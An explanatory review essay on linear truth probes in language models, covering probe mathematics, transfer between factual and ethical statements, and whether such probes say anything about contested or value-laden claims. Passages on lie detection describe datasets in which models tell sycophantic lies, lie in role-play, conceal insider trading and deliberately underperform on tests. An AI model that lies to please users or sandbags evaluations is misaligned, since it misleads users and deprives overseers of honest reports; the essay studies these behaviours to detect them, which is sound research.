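# Do language models' internal truth representations extend to contested and value-laden claims?

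## What a truth probe measures and which claims count as contested

A large language model is a program that reads text and assigns a probability to each word that might come next. As it runs, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, that differ from one sentence to another. A truth probe is a very simple classifier that separates true statements from false ones using only these activations. On plain facts, such as which country a city is in, good probes make almost no mistakes.

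Truth probes are appealing partly because they might detect lies, flagging a false answer even when its wording gives no sign that it is false. But people also ask models about abortion, election fraud and the economy of 2050, and a probe returns a score for statements on those subjects just as it does for statements about cities. It is an open question whether the score means the same thing in both cases. This is hard to test because almost every probe in the literature was trained on statements that nobody disputes.

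### From a sentence to a list of numbers

A model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which moves information from earlier tokens to later ones and recomputes every vector. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a mid-sized model, has 32 layers and uses vectors of 4,096 numbers, so a text of 12 tokens yields 12 such vectors at each layer.

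A probe usually reads one of these vectors, so its builder must choose a token position and a layer. Most builders use the last token of the statement or the full stop after it, because vectors at earlier positions don't contain information from the whole sentence. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) chose the layer with the highest ratio of distance between the true and false groups to scatter within each group, which was layer 12 in Llama 3.1 8B. Other teams test every layer on held-out statements and keep the best, which is usually near the middle of the network.

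### How labelled statements become a direction and a threshold

To build a probe, a researcher collects statements with known answers, runs each through the model, and saves the activation vector *x* together with a label *y*, which is 1 for true and 0 for false. The simplest recipe from there is the difference-of-means probe. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, call it the mass-mean probe. Take the average vector of the true statements, μ₁, and the average of the false ones, μ₀. Then

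θ = μ₁ − μ₀

m = (μ₁ + μ₀) / 2

p(x) = σ(θ · (x − m)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The vector θ is the truth direction. The dot product measures how far a new statement lies along that direction from the midpoint m, and σ maps this distance to a value between 0 and 1. The probe classifies a statement as true if it lies past the midpoint.

A logistic probe has nearly the same form,

p(x) = σ(w · x + b),

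but the researcher finds *w* and *b* by minimising the error on the training labels:

L = −Σ [ y log p(x) + (1 − y) log(1 − p(x)) ],

usually with a penalty on large weights. Here *w* is the direction and *b* sets the threshold. The two recipes can disagree. If some other feature overlaps with truth in the activations, logistic regression tilts its direction to cancel the interference, which helps on the training data but can move the probe away from the direction that truth itself follows. Difference of means does not tilt. (There are also probes that need no labels and look instead for a direction along which a statement and its negation come out opposite.)

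### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose activations had two entries instead of thousands. The true statements in the training set average (3, 1) and the false ones (1, 1). The direction is then (2, 0) and the midpoint is (2, 1), so the second entry has no effect and the probe classifies a statement as true when its first entry exceeds 2. The average true statement gets a raw score of 2 × (3 − 2) = 2, which σ turns into 0.88. The average false statement gets a raw score of −2, which σ turns into 0.12.

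Suppose a disputed claim is at (2.6, 4). Its raw score is 2 × 0.6 = 1.2, so the probe outputs 0.77, or "true". But the claim resembles neither group, because it is 3.0 away from the true average and 3.4 away from the false average, while those two averages are only 2 apart.

The score shows that this claim falls on the same side as the true statements along the one line the probe learned from its training data. It does not show that the claim has a 77% chance of being true, or that the model handles it as it handles a true statement. A claim at (2.6, 1), close to the ordinary true statements, would have received the same score. A two-way probe also cannot return a third verdict, and *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) lists contested claims among those that such probes force into "true" or "false". Even a score near the threshold does not necessarily mean that the model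 treats a claim as undecided.

A more serious problem than the missing third answer is that the training data may not determine the probe's output on a disputed claim. If every training statement has 1 as its second entry, a rival probe with the direction (2, −1) and the same midpoint gives each of them the same score as the original probe did. On the disputed claim, the rival's score is 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 3 = −1.8, which gives an output of 0.14, or "false". Both probes fit the training labels equally well. Difference of means and logistic regression with a penalty on large weights both choose the original probe, but that choice results from how the methods work and is not evidence about the model.

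*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel et al., 2026) reports that the activations for its true and false statements, vectors of 8,192 entries, effectively varied along fewer than 100 dimensions. If disputed claims differ from plain facts along some of the other dimensions, the training data cannot determine how the probe should weigh those differences.

The threshold is also unreliable. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, report that putting statements into chat formatting shifts all of a probe's scores, so they compare groups of statements rather than reading single scores. In the toy example, lowering every score by 1 would move the disputed claim from 2.6 to 1.6, changing its label from "true" to "false" but not its rank among the other statements.

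### AUROC, transfer and steering

Because the threshold that separates true from false statements varies, most papers grade probes by how well they rank statements. The standard measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one. If two true statements score 0.9 and 0.4 and two false ones score 0.5 and 0.1, the probe orders three of the four true–false pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 0.75. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, 1 is perfect, and a value near 0 means that the probe separates the groups well but scores the false statements higher.

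Computing AUROC requires labels. Contested claims have no agreed truth labels, so a researcher can only use a substitute, such as which political party would agree with each claim. A high AUROC then shows that the probe ranks one party's claims above the other's, but not which party is right.

The main evidence that a probe has found something more general than a quirk of its training set is transfer, which is how well a probe trained on one kind of statement works on another. Marks and Tegmark trained probes on comparisons between numbers ("x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y"), and in the larger models these probes labelled translations of Spanish words with over 95% accuracy. Another check tests whether the pattern comes from the model or from fitting the probe. Bao and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B random weights and trained a logistic probe on its activations. The AUROC was 0.50,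 against 1.0 for the same model with its trained weights. The pattern therefore comes from the model's training, but this check doesn't establish what the pattern represents.

Steering tests whether a direction does anything. A researcher adds a multiple of it to the activations while the model runs,

h ← h + αv,

and watches whether the output changes. Marks and Tegmark asked models to label Spanish translations TRUE or FALSE and added or subtracted a truth direction along the way. They graded the effect on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means that the model labels false statements TRUE as confidently as it does real truths. In LLaMA-2-13B, a difference-of-means direction learned from cities and their negations scored 0.85 for turning false into true and 0.97 for the reverse. The logistic direction from the same data scored 0.33 and 0.52, although the two probes classified the translations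 about equally well. A probe can read a pattern accurately along a direction that the model's later computation hardly uses.

*SteerCheck* (2026) argues that when steering along a direction changes a model's output, this does not by itself establish that the concept the direction is labeled with caused the change. Marks and Tegmark also took a direction from text unrelated to facts, some ending in a likely word and some in an unlikely one. That direction classified truth poorly overall, yet it scored 0.70 and 0.54 in the steering test.

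### What Marks and Tegmark found

When Marks and Tegmark began, there was some reason to doubt the idea of a truth direction. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had published a probe with high accuracy on factual statements, but their data contained no negations. When Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann added negations such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*).

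Marks and Tegmark responded with cleaner data, made up of statements about cities and countries, the meanings of Spanish words, and comparisons of numbers, plus versions of these with "not", "and" and "or". In the LLaMA-2 models with 13 and 70 billion parameters, true and false statements formed visibly separate clusters. Probes trained on one topic worked on others, and did so better in larger models. Training on statements together with their opposites improved this transfer further. Bao and colleagues later also found that transfer depended on the model. Probes trained on affirmative statements failed on negated ones for all six topics in Llama-2-7B and succeeded on all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, though they counted any AUROC above 0.5, the chance level, as success.

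These results come from statements that Marks and Tegmark chose to be simple, uncontroversial and unambiguous. From an existing set of hand-labelled claims, they kept only those on which the labellers agreed. They say that their data cannot separate true statements from "commonly believed" ones.

### Four kinds of claim without an agreed label

Truth probes are restricted to settled questions because they need labels, and only settled questions supply them. Herrmann and Levinstein name several claims that cannot go into a good test set, such as "humans have free will" and "Keynesian economics is broadly correct", but they note that these are exactly the kinds of questions on which we would like to know what models think. Claims are left out for different reasons, and some of these are easier to work around than others.

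A *contested empirical claim* is one that evidence bears on but that groups of people dispute. An example from Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026), in *Persona Perspectives*, is "Massive voter fraud occurred in the 2020 election". Courts and election officials looked for such fraud and did not find it, so a researcher could label the claim false. But in American politics that label correlates with party, so a probe trained on claims like this one might learn to recognise a party's claims and score as well as a probe that had learned truth. A set in which the evidence went against each party equally often would help, although someone would still have to judge the evidence for each claim. Kozlowski and colleagues do not attempt that. They drew 9,192 statements from Wikipedia, after screening out articles on controversial subjects, and held back 1,840 of them when training their truth probes. They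 then applied the probes to 360 disputed statements arranged in opposing pairs. The labels on those pairs are a language model's guesses about which side would agree, and Kozlowski and colleagues state explicitly that these labels are not ground truth.

Even carefully chosen facts can be contested. Marks and Tegmark include "The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine" among their sample statements and label it TRUE, but the Russian government, which annexed Crimea in 2014, would call it false.

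*Value claims*, such as "Abortion is morally wrong", concern what is good, right or preferable. No observation would settle whether abortion is wrong, and philosophers disagree about whether claims of this type are true or false at all. People who build datasets with moral labels use the easy cases. In the ethical statements that Ying and colleagues use, for example, the label "true" means that a statement describes behaviour generally recognised as ethical, such as giving a jury the correct information. This kind of label depends on a consensus, which does not exist for abortion.

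*Speculative claims* are about the future or the unknown, and nobody can yet check them. Herrmann and Levinstein give the example "Climate change will cause a global economic recession by 2050." We will eventually learn whether this claim is true, but that won't tell us whether a probe read today's model correctly, because a sensible forecaster can give a 60% probability to an event that then doesn't happen. Speculative claims also need not be contested. For example, people don't argue about whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, though nobody knows.

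The remaining category is *matters of taste*, such as "Coriander tastes good". People disagree about this without any of them being mistaken, and anyone labelling it true or false would have to specify whose taste they meant.

Ordinary political statements often combine these kinds of claim. "The minimum wage does more harm than good" contains an empirical part, about jobs and incomes, and a value part, about what counts as harm and to whom. A single score for the whole sentence cannot show which part produced it.

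### Four things a probe might track

On settled facts, truth coincides with several other properties. "The city of Paris is in France" is true, most people believe it, a model agrees with it when asked, and it is a likely string of words. A probe that tracked any one of these properties would look like a truth probe. Other statements have only some of these properties, so they can help identify which one a probe tracks.

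| Statement | True? | Widely believed? | Endorsed by the model? | Likely as text? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The city of Paris is in France." | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| "The city of Paris is not in France." | no | no | no | yes |
| A popular misconception that the model repeats | no | yes | yes | yes |
| "The Earth is flat", while the model plays a flat-earther | no | no | yes, in the role | yes |
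| "Abortion is morally wrong." | no agreed label | depends on whom one asks | depends on the model and prompt | depends on the context |

Of the rival explanations of what a truth probe measures, text likelihood is the easiest to rule out, at least as the full explanation. After the words "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B gives "France" a higher probability than any other country, even though it makes the sentence false. Truth and text probability correlate at −0.63 across the negated city statements and at −0.89 across the negated Spanish translations. Truth probes often classify these statements correctly, while probes trained to tell likely text from unlikely text do worse than chance on such data. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) showed Llama 3.3 70B a series of questions with wrong answers, under a scoring rule that rewarded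 wrong answers, until a wrong answer became the likelier continuation. A probe trained on plain statements about cities and Spanish words, and their negations, still ranked right answers above wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.982.

Truth is much harder to separate from what most people believe, because the statements suitable for training are nearly always ones that most people get right. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest that "true and believed by most Westerners" and "accepted by the scientific community" would fit the usual data just as well as truth. Popular misconceptions give some help in separating truth from common belief. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite such misconceptions, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that measures based on a model's output score between 0.44 and 0.64, close to chance, while probes trained on labels score between 0.80 and 0.94. The activations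 therefore contain information that distinguishes fact from popular error even where the model gives the popular answer. This does not show that a probe trained on city names would detect that information, and when a claim splits the public in half, "what most people believe" hardly identifies an answer.

Endorsement is a model's agreement with a claim, whether or not the claim is true. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) trained probes on ordinary true and false statements, applied them to models' own answers, and found that the scores predicted when a model would take an answer back. The paper concludes that such probes may measure the model's own judgement, which can be wrong. Endorsement is harder to separate from truth when a model adopts a persona (a character or viewpoint), since it may then agree with claims it would otherwise deny. Sturgeon and colleagues address this by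 comparing false claims that a historical figure would have accepted (for Darwin, that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves) with false claims that the same figure would have rejected. Since all of these claims are false, a difference in score between the two groups cannot reflect a difference in truth.

von Klinski and colleagues take the assistant's ordinary answers as the reference point. Their "default belief" is whatever the model consistently states as a helpful assistant with no incentive to lie. They then discard every question on which that answer is wrong, which makes sense for studying lies but means that truth and default belief never part company in their data. What they can test is whether a probe follows a persona instead. In one test the prompt describes a character who privately believes something false, for example that 7 × 6 = 13, without telling the model to voice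 the belief. The plain-statement probe ranked correct answers above the character's error with an AUROC of only 0.621.

The same probe did far worse when answers differed in a property that isn't in the table, whether they followed instructions. Asked for 7 + 6 with the answer in square brackets, a model might produce "(13)", which is correct but in the wrong format, or "[11]", which is incorrect but formatted as requested. On pairs like this the AUROC was 0.070, meaning the probe nearly always scored the incorrect answer higher. Its training on bare statements outside any chat may partly explain this, but a version adapted to chat reached only 0.105. Adding training questions whose instructions demand a false answer, with labels based on the facts, raised the AUROC to 1.000. This fix requires knowing the correct answers, so researchers couldn't use it to separate truth from endorsement in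 claims about abortion or the economy of 2050, which have no such labels.

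## The view that one truth direction covers factual and ethical claims alike

If one direction in a model's activations separated true from false for every kind of statement, researchers could train a probe on statements about cities and then apply it to moral claims. The strongest evidence for this view comes from Ying and colleagues, who measured how well truth probes transfer among facts, logic, fiction and ethics. But they propose a weaker hypothesis, a spectrum of truth directions in which some work for every kind of statement, some for several kinds and some for only one.

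*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel et al., 2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect a shared direction, at least for facts. In its toy setting, networks first memorised individual facts and later, over a longer stretch of training, learned to separate true from false along a line, which made them better at predicting text. But the setting contained only factual associations, so it gives no direct reason to think that moral claims would follow the same line.

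### Five types of statement

Most of the experiments by Ying and colleagues use Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta. For four of their five types of statement, they had Google's Gemini 3 Pro write 300 to 600 true claims and then make them false by adding "not", changing a quantity or substituting wrong information. They removed poor and ambiguous items by hand, which left about 1,200 statements per type, half of them true. The ethical items come from ETHICS, a dataset of short scenarios with moral labels that Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues introduced in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020).

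| Type | Items | True example | False example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitional | about 1,200 | "Water is a chemical compound with the formula H₂O." | "Water is a chemical compound with the formula CO₂." |
| Empirical | about 1,200 | "Humans have 23 pairs of chromosomes." | "Humans have 24 pairs of chromosomes." |
| Logical | about 1,200 | "99 < 100." | "99 < 90." |
| Fictional | about 1,200 | "Peter Pan can fly." | "Peter Pan cannot fly." |
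| Ethical | 4,000 | a verdict on an act that fits the dataset's moral label | a verdict that contradicts the label |

The ethical items have a different format from the other four types. In those, the user asks for a fact and the statement appears as the model's reply. In the ethical items, the user describes an action and the reply is either "This is wrong" or "This is not wrong". The probe reads only the reply, so the verdict is what counts as true or false, even though the paper's example of an ethical truth is "I told the jury the correct information". "This is wrong" would be a true reply to a description of theft, so it is harder, though not impossible, to explain the ethical results as the probe separating good from bad.

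Ying and colleagues also built two sets of lies. For the set on sycophantic lying, they first asked the model multiple-choice science questions from MMLU, a widely used collection of exam questions, and treated its answers as its beliefs. They then asked each question again, adding an invented biography of an expert, such as a Stanford physics professor, who favoured a particular answer. They kept the cases in which the model switched to the expert's answer. They paired each of these with a case that had the same biography and question, but in which the expert favoured the model's original answer and the model gave it. The model agrees with the expert in both cases but contradicts its earlier answer only in the first.

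The expectation-inverted set contains true and false factual statements that follow an instruction to pretend to be a dishonest person. Because the user expects falsehoods, Ying and colleagues count the true statements as the lies. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, 2026), a follow-up paper on the same data, reports about 4,000 examples in the sycophancy set and 600 in the expectation-inverted set. The rest of the collection consists of three existing benchmarks, which cover lies told while playing a role, concealed insider trading and deliberate underperformance on tests.

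### Where the probes transfer and where they fail

When Ying and colleagues trained and tested a logistic probe on the same kind of data, its AUROC was above 0.95 for every kind. Probes trained on any one of the five truth types also worked well on the other four. For example, a probe trained on definitions ranked empirical statements with an AUROC of 0.99. This transfer is the central result in favour of the view because it includes the ethical items. However, Ying and colleagues chose the layer, probe type and method of combining tokens to get the best transfer among their truth types, so these figures are somewhat favourable.

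The same probes scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic and expectation-inverted lying. Transfer in the other direction also failed. A probe trained on sycophancy scored 0.60 on definitions, and one trained on inverted expectations scored about 0.28 on the five truth types.

The probe scored 0.55 on the inverted expectations set, where the labels count true statements as lies. A probe that perfectly followed literal truth would score 0 and one that perfectly followed dishonesty in context would score 1, so the result fits neither. The instruction to play a dishonest person seems to disturb the pattern that the probe learned, without simply reversing it.

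The sycophancy result also has more than one interpretation. A model that gives up its answer when a professor disagrees may be telling the user what they want to hear, or it may have changed its mind, in which case its new answer is not a lie and a truth probe should not flag it. Llama-3.3-70B switched in only 8.5% of cases, and less often when it had been confident or correct. To exclude weak guesses, Ying and colleagues kept only questions on which the model gave its first answer a probability above 0.5, and in a separate check only those it had first answered correctly. Both filters led to about the same scores. This makes a genuine change of mind less likely but doesn't exclude it, since people who are right sometimes defer to experts too. Probes trained on the sycophancy set itself score high, which shows that the activations differ when the model switches, but not that the model represents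 its new answer as false.

Ying and colleagues then trained a single probe on all the data. It did about as well on each set as the best probe for that set, including the two sets of lies that the narrower probes had failed on.

### A direction can exist without a narrow probe finding it

The joint probe shows that poor transfer between two kinds of statement is not evidence against a common direction. Suppose, for example, that activations have two entries. True factual statements average (1, 0) and false ones (−1, 0), while honest answers to the expert average (0, 1) and sycophantic ones (0, −1). A difference-of-means probe trained on the facts has the direction (2, 0). It gives the second entry no weight, so it cannot tell honest answers from sycophantic ones. A probe trained on sycophancy has the direction (0, 2) and fails on facts for the same reason. If a researcher pools the two sets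 in equal numbers, the true and honest examples average (0.5, 0.5) and the false and sycophantic ones (−0.5, −0.5). The resulting direction, (1, 1), separates both sets, which neither narrow probe does.

Probes' trouble with negated statements is a real example of this. In *Truth is Universal* (2024), Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler found that true and false statements separate along one direction when they are affirmative and another when they are negated, with both directions lying in a shared plane. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that in early layers, a probe trained on affirmative statements almost always ranks false negated statements above true ones.

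A probe can also miss a direction because it had too few labels. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) trained probes on 32 to a million labelled examples from 20 models. On factual statements, a probe for the smallest Qwen2.5 model, with 0.5 billion parameters, needed 8,200 labels to get halfway from guessing to its best performance. A probe for the 72-billion-parameter model needed only 240. These results suggest that 1,200 statements is a reasonable number for a model the size of Llama-3.3-70B, as do the high scores of the probes trained on those statements when tested on data like their training data. The probes therefore probably failed on sycophancy because of what the labels covered rather than how many there were.

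But a general direction may not mean much. In the two-entry example, the direction (1, 1) is just the sum of two unrelated directions, one for facts and one for sycophancy. Pooling would have worked equally well if the second set had been labelled by language instead of honesty. A joint probe can therefore sort all the data with one set of weights even if the model has no single notion of truth that covers all of it. Ying and colleagues suggest that their general directions might be combinations of specific ones.

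The evidence for ethics is better than this, because a probe trained only on facts transferred to ethical items. That probe could not have learned a separate direction for ethics, so whatever it found is shared by the factual claims and the ethical verdicts.

### How similar are two probes?

If factual and ethical probes transfer because they found similar directions, one should be able to see this by comparing the directions. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between them:

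cos(a, b) = a · b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖).

Cosine similarity is 1 when two directions are the same, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. It weights every dimension of the activations equally, although the data hardly vary along most of them. Two probes can therefore look unrelated because their weights differ on dimensions that have almost no effect on their scores.

Ying and colleagues therefore use the Mahalanobis cosine similarity,

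cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / ( √(aᵀΣa) √(bᵀΣb) ),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations in the test data. This matrix records how much each dimension varies and how the dimensions vary together. The quantity aᵀΣb is the covariance of the two probes' scores on the test data, and the two square roots are the standard deviations of those scores. The weighted cosine is thus the ordinary correlation between the scores that the two probes give to the same statements.

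Suppose the first entry of the activations has a variance of 9, the second has a variance of 0.01, and the two vary independently. The probes a = (1, 5) and b = (1, −5) have an ordinary cosine of (1 − 25) / 26 = −0.92, so they look almost opposite. Weighted by variance, their cosine is (9 − 0.25) / (9 + 0.25) = 0.95. The probes differ only in the sign of their second weight, which applies to an entry that barely changes, so they rank statements in nearly the same order.

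For each pair of datasets, Ying and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the two datasets' probes and the AUROC of a probe trained on one dataset and tested on the other. In a linear fit, weighted cosine similarity explained 98% of the variation in AUROC (R² = 0.98), while ordinary cosine similarity explained 56%.

An R² of 0.98 looks like strong evidence about how models organise truth, but the follow-up by Ying and colleagues shows that it mostly reflects how the two measures work. Let *s* be the gap between the average scores of the true and false statements, divided by the typical spread of scores within each group. If the groups are equal in size and their scores follow a bell curve, then

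AUROC = Φ(s / √2),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The weighted cosine with the best possible probe for the target data is close to

s / √(4 + s²)

when that best probe separates the groups very well. As *s* goes from 0 to 1 to 2, the AUROC goes from 0.50 to 0.76 to 0.92 and the weighted cosine from 0 to 0.45 to 0.71. Both curves flatten as *s* grows, so plotting one against the other gives nearly a straight line.

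The same relation held for probes that classify an author's gender (R² = 0.98) and for probes on general language tasks such as topic and sentiment (0.94). It was weaker (0.79) when difference-of-means probes supplied the reference directions. The weighted cosine compares probes better than the ordinary cosine does, and it explains why probes whose directions seem unrelated can still transfer. But it adds no separate evidence that facts and ethics share a representation, because it restates the transfer result in geometric terms. It also requires a probe trained on labelled examples of the target claims, so researchers can't use it to predict how well a factual probe will classify claims about abortion.

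### Separating general directions from specific ones

To show that general and specific directions exist side by side, Ying and colleagues used a method of repeated projection that they call Stratified INLP. In its first stage, they train a probe on all the data and obtain a direction *v*. They then remove that direction from every activation vector,

x ← x − (v · x / v · v) v,

and train a new probe on what remains. The new direction is at right angles to the old one. Repeating these steps gives a series of directions, each of which works for every kind of data. In the next stage, they start from the activations with all of these general directions removed, and run the same procedure on one kind of data at a time. Any direction they find now is one that the general directions did not already include.

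In the two-entry example, removing (1, 1) moves the average true fact to (0.5, −0.5) and the average honest answer to (−0.5, 0.5). These points lie on opposite sides of the origin, so no joint probe can work, although a probe for facts alone still can.

On the real data, the first general direction's accuracy ranged from 85% on logical statements to 100% on insider-trading cases, and the next few directions also did well on every set. (The paper is inconsistent about how many directions the procedure removed at each step.) After removing the general directions, Ying and colleagues could still find directions that were accurate for one kind of data and close to guessing on most others. Finding several general directions in a row is impressive, but each could still be a combination of specific ones. If a model has several separate directions for each kind of statement, a joint probe can combine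 them in several ways.

A different removal experiment provides more evidence about ethics. Ying and colleagues used a method called LEACE to erase everything that a linear probe could use to separate true from false in one of the five types, and then trained new probes on the others. The new probes still worked on their own type, but they transferred to only some of the other types, and which ones depended on what had been erased. To explain this pattern, Ying and colleagues fitted a model that divides the activations into directions shared by different groups of datasets. The model gave the most weight to directions shared by three to six datasets, and they mention ethical, definitional and logical statements as one such group. On this account, ethical verdicts do share directions with facts, but these are mostly directions common to some of the datasets rather than a single direction common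 to all of them.

### Steering with general and specific directions

Ying and colleagues also used steering to test whether their directions change a model's answers. They switched to the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and 1,024 factual questions from SimpleQA. For each question, they compared the correct answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name, and measured

log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer).

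They then added a direction to the model's computation at layer 15 and measured the difference again. Directions specific to one kind of data raised the difference by 0.05 on average, which increased the odds of the correct answer over the wrong one by about 5%. The general direction lowered the difference by 0.07, which reduced those odds by about 7%.

These effects are small and occurred mainly on questions where the model already strongly favoured the correct answer. On those questions, the specific directions added about 0.10 and the general one took away about 0.11. Both had little effect when the model favoured the wrong answer. The specific directions that helped worked mostly by making the wrong answer less likely. The general direction made both answers more likely, but increased the wrong one's likelihood more.

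Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction did badly because it mixes factual truth with sycophancy, which has no role in answering these questions. The sycophancy-specific direction did even worse. If they are right, the general direction is useful for detecting falsehoods across many settings but does not carry the model's judgement about any particular fact. That would weaken the strong form of the view, in which one direction does both. The test contained no moral questions, so it can't show whether a factual direction influences a model's moral verdicts.

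### How post-training moves sycophantic lying away

Ying and colleagues repeated the transfer tests on base models, which are trained to predict text but have not gone through post-training. They seem to have left out the ethical items and trained the probes on the four other types. These probes detected sycophantic lying with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of both the 70B and 8B Llama models, compared with 0.62 and 0.59, respectively, in the chat versions. The probes' directions were also more similar to the sycophancy direction in the base models. Two pairs of Qwen models showed the same change, but only when the probes were trained with a much stronger penalty on large weights.

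Post-training appears to move sycophantic lying away from other falsehoods, though the two were not close even before it. Ying and colleagues propose that this shift might help explain why chat models are more sycophantic than base models, but they did not test whether it causes the behaviour.

In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) argues that the two are closer than these scores suggest. Pandey ranked the attention heads (the components that move information between tokens) of twelve models twice, once by how strongly they responded to false statements and once by how strongly they responded to users' mistaken beliefs. The two rankings shared between 40% and 87% of their top heads. Probes trained on the mistaken-belief data detected false statements with an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.85 in three models and 0.61 in a fourth.

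Pandey argues that transfer was weaker in the earlier work because probes trained on full activations pick up features specific to one task, while a simple difference of averages isolates what the tasks share. But according to the paper's appendix, the scores of 0.83 to 0.85 come from logistic probes on full activations. The labels seem a more likely reason for the difference. Pandey's sycophancy labels mark whether the user's stated answer is wrong, and the probe reads the activations before the model replies, so the task is close to an ordinary test of factual truth. Ying and colleagues' labels mark whether the model's reply contradicts its own earlier answer. The two results can both hold if a model represents a user's error in much the same way as any other false statement, but represents its own giving in differently.

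Pandey also compared two versions of the 70B Llama model with the same base weights but different post-training. The rate of sycophantic agreement fell from 39% to 3.5%, while the share of shared heads fell only from 79% to 71%. Sycophancy can therefore change a lot while most of this overlap remains, which is a reason to be cautious about explaining it by a shift in geometry.

### Agreed morality and disputed morality

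The transfer to ethical items makes the study relevant to contested claims, but Hendrycks and colleagues wanted those items to be clear cases, not moral dilemmas. For the part of the dataset that Ying and colleagues use, crowd workers wrote one short scenario in which the narrator does something clearly wrong and another in which the narrator does not. Other workers relabelled the scenarios, and Hendrycks and colleagues discarded those with low agreement. They also avoided divisive subjects such as mercy killing and capital punishment. The writers were English speakers from the United States, Canada and Great Britain, and Hendrycks and colleagues leave moral judgements from more languages and countries to future work.

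Because of this selection, the study shows that the direction extends to moral claims people agree on, but it does not test disputed ones. The selection also makes it harder to separate truth from common opinion. With factual claims, popular misconceptions help to tell the two apart, but ETHICS has no such cases because its labels are the consensus. A direction that tracked what most people accept would transfer from common knowledge to these verdicts just as well as one that tracked truth.

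Some of the transfer may not involve morality. Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, note that many ETHICS items can be solved from factual plausibility or word choice. They selected 500 items that seemed to require moral judgement and had people and models label them and give reasons. The strongest models matched the majority verdict on 88% to 89% of the items but agreed less with people about the grounds, such as whether an act was wrong because it caused harm or because it broke a promise. On everyday moral cases, the overlap between the principles chosen by a model and a person was 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.42 between two people. The gap is modest, and the reasons a model states may not be what produced its verdict. Still, people who agree that lying to a jury is wrong can have different reasons for thinking so, and those reasons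 can point to different answers on a question like mercy killing, so a model's success on easy cases does not determine which answer its activations would favour on hard ones.

The sycophancy items don't fill this gap. They are science questions with correct answers, so they don't test whether a model adjusts its view of abortion to suit the user. The joint probe doesn't fill it either, because Ying and colleagues tested it on new examples of the kinds of data it was trained on. They warn that even a detector with broad training data may miss unfamiliar kinds of deception. They could repair the failure on sycophancy by adding labelled examples, but disputed moral claims lack such examples.

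## The view that the shared direction is endorsement rather than truth

A probe trained on factual statements also sorts moral verdicts that people agree on, but models endorse most statements of both kinds, so the shared direction might represent endorsement rather than truth. If so, a probe trained on statements about cities could still give informative scores for claims about abortion, but the scores would indicate the model's stance, not the correct answer.

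*Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) notes that a probe may track what a person mentioned in the text would believe. On the endorsement view, the similar worry is that the probe may track the model's own opinion.

### An axis built from value judgements

In *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, Lu, Song and Wang (2025) argue that models judge what is good and what is true along one dimension, which they call the valence-assent axis. Valence means how good or bad something is, and assent means agreement with a claim. Most of their experiments use Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a chat model from Alibaba. They gave it 175 value statements on 40 topics, such as "Abortion should be a legal option", and asked it to answer A for support or B for oppose. In a second version, the model rated its support from 0 to 9.

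Instead of training a probe, they used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The first principal component is the unit vector *v* that maximises the variance of

v · (x − x̄),

where x̄ is the average activation vector. The second component captures as much of the remaining variance as possible at right angles to the first, and so on. If activations had two independent entries with variances of 9 and 1, the first component would point along the first entry and explain 90% of the variance. The method uses no labels, and its directions have no natural sign, so Lu and colleagues turned theirs so that positive scores meant support.

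They chose 134 statements so that the model supported about half, and took activations at the last token of each prompt, just before the model answers. At layer 28 of 48, the first component explained 26.3% of the variance and had a correlation of 0.892 with the model's decision. No other component had a correlation above 0.3.

The model's decision turned out to be the main source of variation, a result the set-up encourages. The model is about to choose between two answers, and it chooses each for roughly half the statements. In Ying and colleagues' data, where the model states facts without judging them, true and false statements are intermixed along the directions of highest variance. Judgement may dominate the activations mainly when the model is prompted to judge.

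Lu and colleagues then compared this axis with two others. For valence, they had the model classify 80 words, such as "gain" and "loss", as positive or negative, and took the first component of its activations. Scores on this valence axis correlated at 0.964 with those on the original axis. For truth, they had the model judge 100 statements about the order of letters in the alphabet, half of them true, as right or wrong. The correlation with the original axis was 0.995, and a similar test with sums such as "1 + 2 = 3" gave 0.988.

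### Steering answers and the reasons for them

Lu and colleagues also steered the model along the axis, at strengths from −1 (towards opposing) to 1 (towards supporting). In two factual tasks, the model had to write out its reasoning before answering. One task asked about the alphabetical order of words, and the other used 30 yes-or-no questions from TruthfulQA.

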